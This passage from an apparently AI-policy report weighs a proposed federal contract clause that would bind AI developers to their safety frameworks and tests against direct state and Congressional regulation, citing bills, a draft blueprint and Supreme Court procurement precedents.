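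The case depends heavily on the message disclosed on 2 November. Without it, the developer could plausibly have said that the manager made an honest mistake about faulty runs. The agency would still have rejected the update, but it would have had little basis for a referral. The assessor's access to the logs was just as important. If the assessor had seen only the attachment, the 3% figure might have gone unchallenged until an employee came forward.

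### Would the clause survive its critics?

Tests go out of date quickly. Developers release new models several times a year, while the Pentagon has until January 2028 to finish its first round of assessments. If officials wrote the tests into the clause, they would have to amend it whenever a better one appeared. They could instead put the tests in Schedule A, have CAISI revise it every six months, and have developers agree in advance to use the edition in force at each update. Developers might resist this open-ended promise, so the contract could let them leave without penalty if a revision made compliance much more expensive.

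Rules meant for large companies could burden small ones. The Foundation for American Innovation's *GSA and the Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* warned that a badly structured clause could shrink the supplier base by forcing vendors to build separate federal versions of their products. The thresholds deal with most of this problem, because a reseller with 20 employees would cite the safety case its developer had filed with GSA instead of writing its own. The developer might still raise its prices or refuse to sign, and the reseller would then lose the sale.

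The clause could also encourage developers to write weaker frameworks, since they would be promising to follow them. Schedule A sets a minimum, but a developer whose framework goes beyond it would still have a reason to cut back before signing. The August blueprint partly addresses this by letting the regulator require a stronger measure of everyone in the next revision once one developer proves that it works. CAISI could do the same with Schedule A. An agency could also give a higher score to an offer with a stronger framework, which would reward the developer for the extra commitments.

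Contract terms offer no good protection against a change of administration. Americans for Responsible Innovation conceded in its May letter that the next administration could easily reverse a temporary order, and asked Trump to work with Congress on a statute. GSA's own drafts show how much the terms can change. Baker Botts, in *GSA's New AI Clause*, read the March version as prohibiting vendors from maintaining any safety restrictions. At best, the illustrative clause would stay in signed contracts for a year or two, and developers might keep the testing systems they had built for it.

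### Contract clause or direct regulation?

A law can cover developers that sell nothing to the government. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish safety information and report incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. By August 2026, three states had laws requiring published safety frameworks, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. Illinois went furthest with SB 315, which Mintz describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that these laws and similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts share core priorities.

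The August blueprint points out that the state laws do not guarantee that a framework is any good. The illustrative clause would add minimum tests and a version of the framework that the developer cannot quietly weaken. A developer that already pays for an Illinois audit could also submit it as part of its assessor's review, which would make the federal clause cheaper to accept.

Members of Congress have proposed national rules along the same lines. A 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and hire a licensed auditor, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It would also give CAISI a statutory basis. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* describes a later bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and incident reports. Under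 that bill, any developer training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations would file transparency reports, and larger developers would also have to publish a framework and undergo an annual audit, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

| | Illustrative clause | Direct regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those willing to sign | All those above a legal threshold |
| Models used only inside the company | Only planned replacements for the delivered model | All of them, under the August blueprint |
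| Stopping a dangerous model | The agency stops using it | The August blueprint would let officials halt it for 72 hours, or longer if they ask a court for an extension |
| Time to adopt | Possibly weeks, through a class deviation | Usually years |
| Time to undo | Possibly weeks | Another act of Congress or a state legislature |

Direct regulation is the better tool for most developer-level practices. The case for a clause is that Congress has not agreed on a law, mainly because members disagree about whether to displace state AI laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework proposed so far, but judged it harmful overall as written because it would displace so many state laws. The FRONTIER Act would displace fewer, and the August blueprint would set only a minimum and let states require more. The dispute continued in late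 November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported that EPIC had contested every federal attempt to displace state laws since December 2025.

If Congress displaced SB 53 without replacing it, a developer could stop publishing its framework, but it would still have to follow the version attached to its federal contract, because that duty would come from the contract, not California law.

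State purchasing rules would be less legally secure. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that barred repeat violators of federal labour law from state contracts, because Wisconsin was using its purchases to regulate. In *Boston Harbor* (1993), the Court let a Massachusetts agency require a union agreement on its own construction project. A California certification would resemble the Massachusetts requirement if it covered the chatbot the state is buying, but would look much more like Wisconsin's law if it covered how the developer runs its whole business.
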